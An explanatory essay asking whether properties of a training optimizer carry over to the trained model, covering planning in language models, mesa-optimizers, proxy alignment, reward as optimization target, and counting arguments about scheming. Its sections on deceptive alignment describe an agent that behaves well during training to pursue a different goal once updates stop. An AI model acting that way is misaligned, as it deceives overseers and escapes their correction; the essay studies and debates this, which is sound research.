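# Do the Properties of a Training Optimizer Carry Over to the Model It Trains?

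## Training procedures, trained models and the properties that might carry over

In machine learning, an optimizer is the rule that changes a model's internal numbers during training so that the model scores better on some chosen measure. Gradient descent, a family of such rules, trains almost every modern neural network, including the language models behind chatbots. The optimizer is separate from the network and runs only during training, after which people use the network without it. Someone predicting how a network will behave may reason from what they know about its optimizer, which works only for properties that carry over to the network.

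A language model appears able to plan ahead, although gradient descent, the procedure that trains it, does not. At each step, gradient descent makes the small change to the model's numbers that would reduce the present error fastest, without comparing possible futures. The training also scores the model on only one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for planning in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the result in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series on the inner workings of networks. They gave the model the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the first word of the second line, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and the alternative "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the words in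 the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected activity for an unrelated word, and 70% of the time the model wrote a line that ended on it.

They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned in the rest or their tools had missed the plan. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that planning across a single line counts against the view that a next-word predictor can look just one word ahead. That is enough to show that we can't infer that a model lacks foresight from the fact that its training rule does. Other inferences from the training rule to the model may still hold, and judging them requires some knowledge of what training does.

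### One step of gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually begins with random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on known examples, and the optimizer changes the weights to lower that loss, L.

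To do so it needs the gradient, written ∇L, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the optimizer moves the weights the opposite way:

w ← w − α∇L

Here w stands for the weights, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

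A network with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it outputs w times x, and the training data is one example, in which x = 2 should give 6. The squared-error loss is L = (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With α = 0.05, the first step gives w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The slope is now −9.6, so the second step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07. Each further step brings w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

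If α is 0.3 instead, the first step carries w from 1 to 5.8, far past 3, and the loss rises from 16 to 31.36. Gradient descent lacks foresight only in the sense that its formula uses the slope at the current weight and doesn't check where the step will land.

Calculating the exact gradient over trillions of words at every step would take far too much compute, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information* (2026) describes Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which adapt the learning rate during training. Adam does this by keeping running averages of past gradients, so each update depends on earlier steps as well as the current one, but still not on later ones.

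### What changes in training and what changes in use

Training changes a model's weights, but ordinary use does not. When someone types a question to a trained model, the network uses those weights to compute intermediate values for that input, called activations. In the toy example, once w has reached 3, an input of 5 gives 15 and an input of 7 gives 21, while w stays at 3. The "rabbit" at the line break was a pattern of activations that existed only while the model was working on that poem, but training produced the weights that made it possible.

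The word "learning" covers two processes. One is the slow adjustment of a model's weights during training. The other, called in-context learning, happens when a model gets better at a task because its input contains examples or instructions, while its weights stay the same. We can't infer the speed of in-context learning from the speed of training alone.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). If that probability is 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; if it is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Each training step makes the tokens in the current batch slightly more probable.

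Later stages, called post-training, often use reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces an output, such as a solution to a problem or a move in a game, without a text that supplies the right answer. A person or a program assigns the output a reward, and the optimizer shifts the weights to make outputs that earned high rewards more likely. The mathematics hardly changes, since raising a reward is the same as lowering its negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use.

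### The rule, the objective and the data

People often use "the optimizer" to mean training as a whole, which has three parts that developers can vary separately. The update rule is the formula for changing the model's weights, such as SGD or Adam. The training objective is the score that the rule improves, either a loss or a reward. The data are the examples or situations on which the model is scored. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides training similarly, but groups the objective and the data as "the task" and includes the learning algorithm and the network's architecture in the optimizer.

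The couplet looks less strange once the update rule, the objective and the data are considered separately. The update rule does not look ahead. The objective doesn't seem to either, but this is partly because it is written as a score for one token at a time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) explains that the next-token losses over a document add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole document, so minimizing the total loss maximizes that probability. The data came from people, many of whom had a rhyme in mind before they wrote the line, so a network that computes the likely rhyme early has a better chance of predicting the words that lead up to it.

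There is some direct evidence that the data matter here. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before a model's first output contains about its later outputs. For strings from a formal grammar, where neighbouring symbols determine most of what follows, this information was mainly about the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, the computation also contained a good deal of information about more distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. Gradient descent does not look ahead on either task, so this property cannot explain the difference.

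### Which properties are in question

Five properties of training recur in arguments about trained models. The last is inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

| Property | In training by gradient descent | In a model that shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower the loss, or raise the reward | The model would select its outputs by that same measure |
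| Method of search | Small changes to one current set of weights | The model would improve one current answer by small changes, instead of comparing many |
| Foresight | None; each step depends on the present slope | The model would compute each output without regard to later ones |
| Speed of learning | Very many small steps over a great deal of data | The model would need about as many examples to pick up something new in use |
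| Inductive bias | Some solutions win out over others that fit equally well | The model would lean the same way when it solves a problem itself |

A property of the training optimizer can also affect a model without the model having that property itself. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all optimizers of this kind to favour simple solutions. If they are right, a trained network will tend to be simpler than it might have been, but this leaves open whether the network will itself favour simple explanations when given a few data points as input. They use a bottle cap to illustrate how something can be optimized without being an optimizer. A cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. They think the same is true of most image classifiers, which training has optimized for low error but which do not optimize anything themselves.

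Finding a trace of the training rule in a model and showing that the model has the property itself require different evidence. To find a trace, researchers can train networks with different rules and compare the results. To show that a model has the property itself, they need to establish what the model computes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words that prepare for it. They argue that being able to read the later word off the activations is too weak a test, because one could also read later numbers off the activations of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

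Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones taken from a poem with a different rhyme. The new line followed the replacement only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line, so the information at their line breaks was present but had almost no effect on the rhyme.

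A model's written plan is no more reliable as evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained with RL to play tic-tac-toe. The model wrote out conditional plans of several moves and chose the best move, but it described the board incorrectly in the same passage.

### Models that are themselves optimizers

The most consequential property that a model might share with its training process is being an optimizer. Engineers use that word for the update rule, but Hubinger and colleagues needed a broader definition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, which searches through possible weights, qualifies, and so does a route planner. The definition depends on a system's internal algorithm rather than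 its behaviour, a choice that other researchers have since disputed.

The base optimizer is the one that trains the model, and its objective is the training objective. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to select among its options is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the term describes the whole network, by the kind of algorithm it runs, rather than a small agent inside it. They also give reasons to expect mesa-optimizers on some tasks more than others. A mesa-optimizer need not resemble its base optimizer in any way beyond being an optimizer. For example, a local search through weights could produce a model that searches through plans several moves deep. The research group EleutherAI sees this as the difficulty, because studying the base optimizer may reveal little about the mesa-optimizer.

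"Mesa" is Greek for "inside" and a play on "meta". A meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer appears one level below. The idea is older than the name, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Mesa Optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai titled "'friendly' humans?". The entry gives "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" as earlier terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article on optimization daemons on the website Arbital, probably in 2016. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace "daemon", which had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and which they thought made the model sound too much like a person.

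The names Hubinger and colleagues gave the two alignment problems are also still in use. Outer alignment is the problem of getting the training objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that produced good scores, so the two can differ even if the programmers made no mistake in the training objective. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a door, or it may go just as capably to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that goes to the red object pseudo-aligned.

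The two agents behaved indistinguishably in the original mazes. Hubinger made this point about a similar maze on the podcast AXRP, and added that the same is true of a model with an internal objective and a model with only a bundle of heuristics, if both perform identically in training. The training score cannot favour either model, so in Hubinger's account inductive bias determines which one training produces.

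## Why a model need not share the properties of the process that trained it

An update in gradient descent contains no instruction to copy the optimizer. If a model ends up resembling the process that trained it, something else must have caused the resemblance. In numbered premises:

1. An update depends on the model only through how small changes to its weights would change the loss.
2. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples.
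3. Many different internal programs give the same outputs on those examples.
4. Nothing in the loss or the update compares the model with the optimizer.

So a property of the optimizer should appear in the model only if it helps lower the loss, inductive bias favours programs that have it, or the training data describe it.

Premise 2 has exceptions, since developers sometimes penalize large weights. Hubinger and colleagues note that such selection on a model's internals is usually very coarse.

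A version of the earlier toy network with two weights, u and v, illustrates premises 1 and 3. It outputs u × v × x and should output 6 for an input of 2. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 1.5) both give the right answer for every input. The loss and its gradient are zero at both pairs, so training changes neither.

Away from the solution, the way the product is split between the two weights affects the next training step. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) give identical outputs because both products are 1. But the slopes are −16 and −16 for the first pair and −32 and −8 for the second, so one step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes the products to about 1.35 and 1.71. The two networks now give different outputs. Effects like this, across billions of weights, are one source of inductive bias.

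The three routes cover every case only if we read "inductive bias" broadly. Engineers can build a property into the network by hand, as they did with the tree search in the strongest chess and Go programs of 2019. A property can also be a by-product of learning something else. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts people, who often optimize, might reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. The random starting weights may also leave a property that neither helps nor hurts, although chance doesn't make a model especially likely to match its optimizer.

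If all of these count as inductive bias, the list of routes is complete, but almost by definition. The list is still useful because anyone who predicts that a property will carry over has to say by which route. The routes also overlap. For example, a language model learns what its data describe because doing so lowers the loss, and it can learn how gradient descent works without working that way itself.

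### Foresight, learning speed and objective

Gradient descent lacks foresight, but there is no obvious reason for a model it trains to lack it too, since planning ahead helps a model predict text that people planned. Inductive bias could still make planning harder to learn, because gradient descent must reach a planner through small changes, nearly all of which improve the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability, and point out that a search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place. Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets suggest that training can overcome this obstacle, at least for plans one line long.

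There is also no obvious way for the optimizer's slow learning to carry over to the model. Suppose a novel introduces a character with an unusual name. A model that picks up the name from one mention will predict the following pages better than a model that needs a thousand mentions. The loss therefore favours fast learning from the input, however slowly the weights change.

Whether a model shares the training objective is harder to settle. A model that selected its outputs by that objective would score well in training, but so would an agent that was trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red and learned to head for red things. Only inductive bias and the training data can determine which kind of model training produces, and most of the dispute is about which kind they favour.

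### When training should produce a model that searches

Hubinger and colleagues do expect training to produce optimizers on some tasks, but because search is useful there, not because the base optimizer also searches. They treat optimization as work that either training or the finished model can do, and measure it in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the N situations as ready-made responses. The work applied to each situation is then

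(P − f(x)) / N + x

The best x is the point at which one more bit of search would use N bits of training's optimization. If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, then with 10 situations the best model gets 997.5 bits per situation from ready-made responses and 5 from search. With 100 situations, it gets 75 and 50. With 200, it gets all 100 bits from search, which uses all of training's optimization. The more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of a model that works out its own answers.

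Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different response, and that a search procedure is equally hard to find however varied the environment is. Real situations overlap, so ready-made responses work in more of them than the formula suggests.

Their other main reason is compression. A general procedure for solving mazes takes far fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn through one long maze. If training favours short programs, it might find the general procedure even when it uses only one maze. By contrast, a few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a model has little to gain from searching.

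A penalty on program length favours search, but search takes time when the model runs, so a penalty on running time favours stored responses. Memory also favours search, because a model that can save intermediate results has longer to finish a computation. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought training would do most of the optimizing for many models, because those models used far more computation in training than in use. Developers now use much more computation when running models, which by this reasoning makes search more worthwhile than it was.

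### How the model's objective can come apart from the training objective

Suppose training does produce a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as a pair of nested maximizations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the model's weights, π_θ is its policy (its rule for choosing actions), O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the mesa-objective, and E is the expected value. The second line assumes, for simplicity, that the model finds the best policy for its own objective. The base optimizer scores only the policy, so it favours a mesa-objective only for the behaviour that objective produces.

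This leaves several ways for a model to do well in training with a different objective.

| Form | Why the model scores well in training | Example | When its behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alignment | It pursues something that goes along with the training objective | A cleaning robot maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner | It finds an easier source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant |
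| Approximate alignment | Its internal version of the objective is close but inexact | A network cannot represent the training objective perfectly | The error starts to matter in new situations |
| Suboptimality alignment | A mistake leads it to act well despite a different objective | A robot that minimizes the amount of stuff in existence cleans a room, because it treats removed dirt as destroyed | It corrects the mistake |

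More informative training data would not always reveal that a model is pursuing a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward that depends only on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so selecting on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

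Proxies may even have an advantage, because a model whose goal is defined in terms of dust does not have to work out how dust relates to a clean room each time it acts. In this account, a limit on running time therefore makes mesa-optimizers less likely to appear, but makes those that do appear more likely to pursue proxies.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model does well in training because doing so serves a different objective later. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes and is trained only after each of the first two. The training objective rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes it and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can reach B in the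 other three.

The example stipulates that the agent knows all this. In general, deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some knowledge of the training objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Such a model represents the training objective accurately but uses it only as a fact about its surroundings, without adopting it as its own objective. Further training may not correct this, because once the model always behaves as training rewards, its own objective hardly affects its outputs and there is little pressure to change it.

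### Reward as a multiplier in the update

Reinforcement learning might seem to give the objective its best chance of carrying over, since textbooks commonly describe the agent as something that maximizes reward. The researcher Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". It concerned policy-gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms. In the simplest of them, the update after a single action is

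w ← w + αR ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward sets how far the weights move, so a reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1. More recent methods first subtract an estimate of the expected reward, so an action that does worse than expected becomes less likely. In either case the reward is a multiplier in the update, and the model need not receive it as an input or represent it.

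Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The update strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were for recognizing and gripping trash. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but its training has not made that a reason to press the button. Turner adds that a robot that aims to put trash away has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

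Turner answers the objection that training selects models for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. The essay reserves "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. High scores in training cannot show that an agent would do this, because reward and task completion occur together in training.

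*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's argument from the essayist Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Some agents choose among possible plans by predicting the reward of each one as they run, and Turner's essay did not claim to cover these agents. Some of the disagreement also comes from the phrase "the agent's target", which can mean what the RL algorithm increases or what the trained policy pursues.

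Turner had argued that an agent would not be thinking about reward early in training, so there would be no such thoughts to strengthen. Another reply is that a language model, unlike Turner's robot, has usually read a great deal about reward before RL begins. If it considers how to earn reward and then produces a good answer, the update can strengthen that reasoning along with the rest. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't think ordinary RL will produce them by itself.

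According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model that scores highly under RL might be pursuing reward, following a mixture of habits that depend on context, or pursuing an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *What goals will AIs have?* adds the possibility that it pursues distorted versions of the goals that developers wrote down. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The same post cautions that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them.

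Turner's argument therefore shows that we can't infer that a model wants reward from the fact that training raises reward. We would need evidence about particular models to conclude that they want something else.

### Counting the goals that fit

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues briefly argued from the number of objectives that fit the training data. They said that when the training environment cannot distinguish between objectives, there are many more ways for a mesa-optimizer to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned.

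The researcher Joe Carlsmith later set out a version about scheming, which is close to deceptive alignment. In this version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until training ends, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

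Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers almost everywhere else. If we judged by this count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it generalizes.

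Ordinary training avoids functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly and fail on new data. These networks did no better than chance on the test set, and their weights were usually quite close to those of networks that generalize. Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them.

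Evan Hubinger replied that their parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights, because training selects weights and many settings can implement the same function. In a model with 20 bits of memory, for example, a general rule for addition might take up 8 bits. The other 12 can hold anything, so 4,096 settings implement the rule. A table of memorized answers might take up 15 bits, leaving 5 to determine what the model does on new sums, which allows at most 32 functions. Memorizing therefore wins by up to 32 to 1 if we count functions, but the rule wins by at least 128 to 1 if we count settings. Since counting settings correctly predicts generalization, the failure of counting functions does not discredit counting arguments in general.

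But a count that favours simple programs might still favour unintended goals. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described a program that pursues whatever goal happens to be written in its leftover memory. The program is short because it doesn't specify the goal, and very few of the goals it could end up with match the intended one. The commenter added that deception takes extra computation, so it is less likely if training favours fast programs.

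So both sides accept that counting functions is a mistake, but they disagree about whether anyone can count over a network's weights instead. Hubinger said that we don't yet understand the space of weights well enough to make the argument there effectively. Turner took this as a reason to disregard counting arguments until somebody produces a valid one. That goes a little far, since a rough argument can justify investigating a risk even if it can't support an estimate of the risk's size. But you can't infer that training will probably find a bad goal from the fact that many goals fit unless you know the inductive biases, and the count was supposed to make up for not knowing them.

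Belrose and Pope also question whether goals can be counted separately from behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many treatment plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. The system searches and has an explicit objective, so it seems to be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Yet they argue that, with a huge number of proposals, it would find plans that happen to get extreme scores from the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. This shows that a system with an internal objective need not coherently pursue the goal we name that objective after. It offers less reassurance about safety, since patients would still go untreated.

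Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares these arguments to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution could modify proteins that already worked, so it never had to draw a whole one at random. Developers likewise start from existing systems and use data that people wrote, so they do not draw a mind at random from all possible minds. This is a good answer to arguments from the size of the whole space, but it is weaker against the red-door problem, because human data can make a model likely to have human concepts without determining which of several objectives that fit the data it pursues.

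### What ignorance supports

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show why ignorance alone yields no probability. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle, and the puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats the possibilities evenly, so the probability is undefined until we know how we choose the chord. Similarly, the share of friendly goals depends on whether we count goals, programs or settings of the weights, and training does not sample evenly from any of them.

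A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard to create a selection process that favours legs. We don't know how hard it is to create one that reliably favours friendly goals, and we can't infer this from the size of the space of possible goals. The author still allows that counting provides some evidence, though this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

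If we can infer little about a model from the optimizer that trained it, several confident arguments fail. We can't conclude that a model is incapable of scheming just because gradient descent doesn't plan, or that it wants to help people just because people rewarded it for helping. We also can't conclude that it will seize control of its reward just because RL raises reward, or that its goals will be alien just because most possible goals are. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours. It objects that they offer no theory that data could prove wrong.

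The same standard applies to confident optimism. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but an estimate that low also needs positive reasons to think that training avoids it. The reasons they offer are all claims about inductive bias. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They also say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

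Experiments can test both claims, which makes the claims better evidence than a count of possible goals. But the point about shallow networks has weakened since 2024. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each step can build on earlier steps, so the depth of the network no longer limits the length of the chain.

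## How far gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically the same

People arguing about inductive bias often compare gradient descent to natural selection, which also improves things in small steps without foresight. How much we can infer about one process from the other depends partly on how closely they match. Several researchers have derived conditions under which a simplified form of evolution follows the gradient. Most of these results concern the average direction of change. We learn less from them about the size of the steps and the noise around them, which can also affect what kind of network training produces.

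### Random mutations that average to gradient descent

In neuroevolution, a network learns by random mutation and selection. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed one of its simplest forms, which uses a single network and never calculates a gradient. Each step has three parts:

1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Call the whole set of changes ε.
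2. Measure the resulting change in the loss, ΔL.
3. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, exp(−βΔL)), and otherwise go back to the old one.

The procedure therefore keeps every mutation that lowers the loss and some that raise it. The larger the constant β, the fewer harmful mutations survive.

If σ is small, the loss is close to a straight slope over the distance of one mutation, so ΔL ≈ ε·∇L, the sum of each weight's change times its slope. Now pair each mutation ε with its opposite, −ε, which is equally likely. Suppose ε lowers the loss by a small amount d. The procedure always keeps ε. It keeps −ε, which raises the loss by d, with probability exp(−βd), or about 1 − βd. The average movement from the pair is

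½[ε − (1 − βd)ε] = ½βdε

Without selection the two mutations would cancel, and this remainder is all that selection adds. Since d = −ε·∇L, the remainder equals −½β(ε·∇L)ε. To average it over all mutations, note that changes to different weights are independent, so their products average to zero, while the square of each change averages to σ². This leaves

average step = −(βσ²/2)∇L

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. On top of the average there is random noise, with a standard deviation of about σ in every weight at every step.

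If β is infinite, the procedure keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss, and the approximation 1 − βd no longer works. Whitelam and colleagues treat this case separately and find

average step = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the average step about 0.4σ long, whether the slope is steep or gentle. The paper compares this to clipped gradient descent, a common variant that limits the length of each step.

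### How much of the movement is progress

If σ = 0.001, β = 100 and the gradient has length 1, the average step is 100 × 0.001² / 2 = 0.00005, while the noise along the gradient is about 0.001, twenty times as large. Progress grows in proportion to the number of steps and accumulated noise only with its square root, so both reach 0.02 after about 400 steps. A computed gradient with the same learning rate moves the weights by 0.00005 in exactly the right direction on every step.

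The noise also moves the weights in every other direction. In a network with a million weights, 400 mutations that all survived would move the weights a distance of about 20, of which 0.02 would be progress. If the loss curves upward in many of those directions, most mutations raise it, and σ has to be even smaller for the derivation to hold.

A steep slope causes a similar problem. The one-weight network from earlier has a slope of −16 at w = 1, so a mutation of −0.001 raises its loss by about 0.016. With β = 100, βd is about 1.6, and the approximation 1 − βd gives an impossible probability of about −0.6.

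Making σ smaller improves the approximation but, for a fixed β, does not remove the noise. Each mutation adds less noise, but the network needs more mutations to cover the same distance. With a gradient of length 1, the noise exceeds the progress until the network has moved a distance of 2/β along the gradient, whatever the value of σ. If β is infinite, however, the noise over a given distance shrinks as the mutations get smaller.

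Whitelam and colleagues found both patterns when they trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave. With infinite β, individual runs of a 90-weight network stayed near the path that gradient descent took, and the average of 1,000 runs nearly matched it, although the largest weights differed somewhat. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same as the network that gradient descent produced. With β = 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, although their average still approximated it. When the mutations were much larger, even the average differed from gradient descent.

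They conclude that the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore generalize in the same way. The evidence supports this for infinite β and very small mutations. For finite β, the average of many runs may not resemble any single run. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1, and training starts at w = 0, where the slope is zero. Gradient descent stays at 0 and learns nothing. Mutation takes about half the runs towards 1 and half towards −1, so each run finds a solution, but their average is also 0.

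### Sourbut's model of natural selection

Oliver Sourbut proved a similar result for a simplified model of natural selection. In his model, a genome is a list of real numbers. A parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of winning depends only on how much fitter it is than the copy, and never falls as that advantage grows.

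The proof uses symmetry. For a very small mutation, the change in fitness depends only on how far the mutation moves the genome along the fitness gradient. Every mutation that also moves the genome sideways has a mirror image that moves it equally far along the gradient and equally far sideways in the opposite direction. The two are equally likely to occur and to win, so their sideways movements cancel on average. Every uphill mutation also has a downhill opposite that is equally likely to occur but no more likely to win. As long as fitter mutants win more often, the average step points straight up the fitness gradient. If loss is defined as negative fitness, the same step points straight down the loss gradient, as in gradient descent.

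Sourbut's argument covers many selection rules, whereas Whitelam and colleagues assumed a specific one. But Sourbut's argument does not determine the step size. It also rests on six assumptions, and Sourbut thinks none of them is wholly true of real evolution.

| Assumption | In nature | Without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Fitness depends on the environment and on other organisms | Each step may still go uphill, but the hill moves, and populations can cycle or settle into a lasting mixture of types |
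| Genomes are continuous and have a fixed length | DNA is a sequence of discrete letters that can grow or shrink | There is no exact gradient, only differences between neighbouring genomes |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some changes are more common than others | The average step leans towards the common mutations |
| Mutations are infinitesimal | They are small but finite | The step only approximates the gradient, and its size depends on the strength of selection |
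| The population is one parent and its two offspring | Many mutants compete at once | The proof still works if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one appears |
| Organisms do not exchange genes | Sex and gene transfer combine mutations from different ancestors | The proof needs a new assumption about mixing |

The first assumption excludes much of biology. If most animals in a population are female, a gene for having sons spreads, but it loses its advantage once males are common. The gene's fitness depends on how many other animals carry similar genes, so no fixed landscape describes it. Sourbut compares this to self-play, in which a game-playing program trains against versions of itself and its opponents improve as it does. Ordinary training on a fixed set of text has no equivalent.

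Gene exchange can help the proof because, if genes eventually mix through the whole population, each small mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect, even when many are circulating. Sourbut uses this to derive a gradient step for a large population. But universal mixing rules out speciation, in which a population splits into groups that stop exchanging genes. After a split, no single genome represents the whole population, whereas gradient descent always has one current set of weights. The models also leave out learning during an organism's life, culture, and conflict between genes in the same genome.

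### Whether this is stochastic gradient descent

Sourbut called the result an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The critic nostalgebraist objected that SGD is a particular procedure, not just gradient descent with some noise added. SGD's noise comes from its random batches, so its structure depends on the data. For example, if two weights both have an average slope of zero, but each training example pushes them both up or both down, SGD will always move them together. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises one weight and lowers the other is just as likely as one that raises both, and selection favors neither, so the two weights move independently.

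The step size also differs. In plain SGD the learning rate does not depend on the gradient, but in Sourbut's model it can, and how it does so depends on the selection rule. The derivation also requires infinitesimal steps, while much of SGD's practical value comes from working well with fairly large ones.

Nostalgebraist thought it unremarkable that the gradient emerged from the mathematics. Mutations in the model have no preferred direction, and over a tiny distance the fitness function's only directional property is its gradient, so the average step could hardly point anywhere else. By that standard, almost any optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent.

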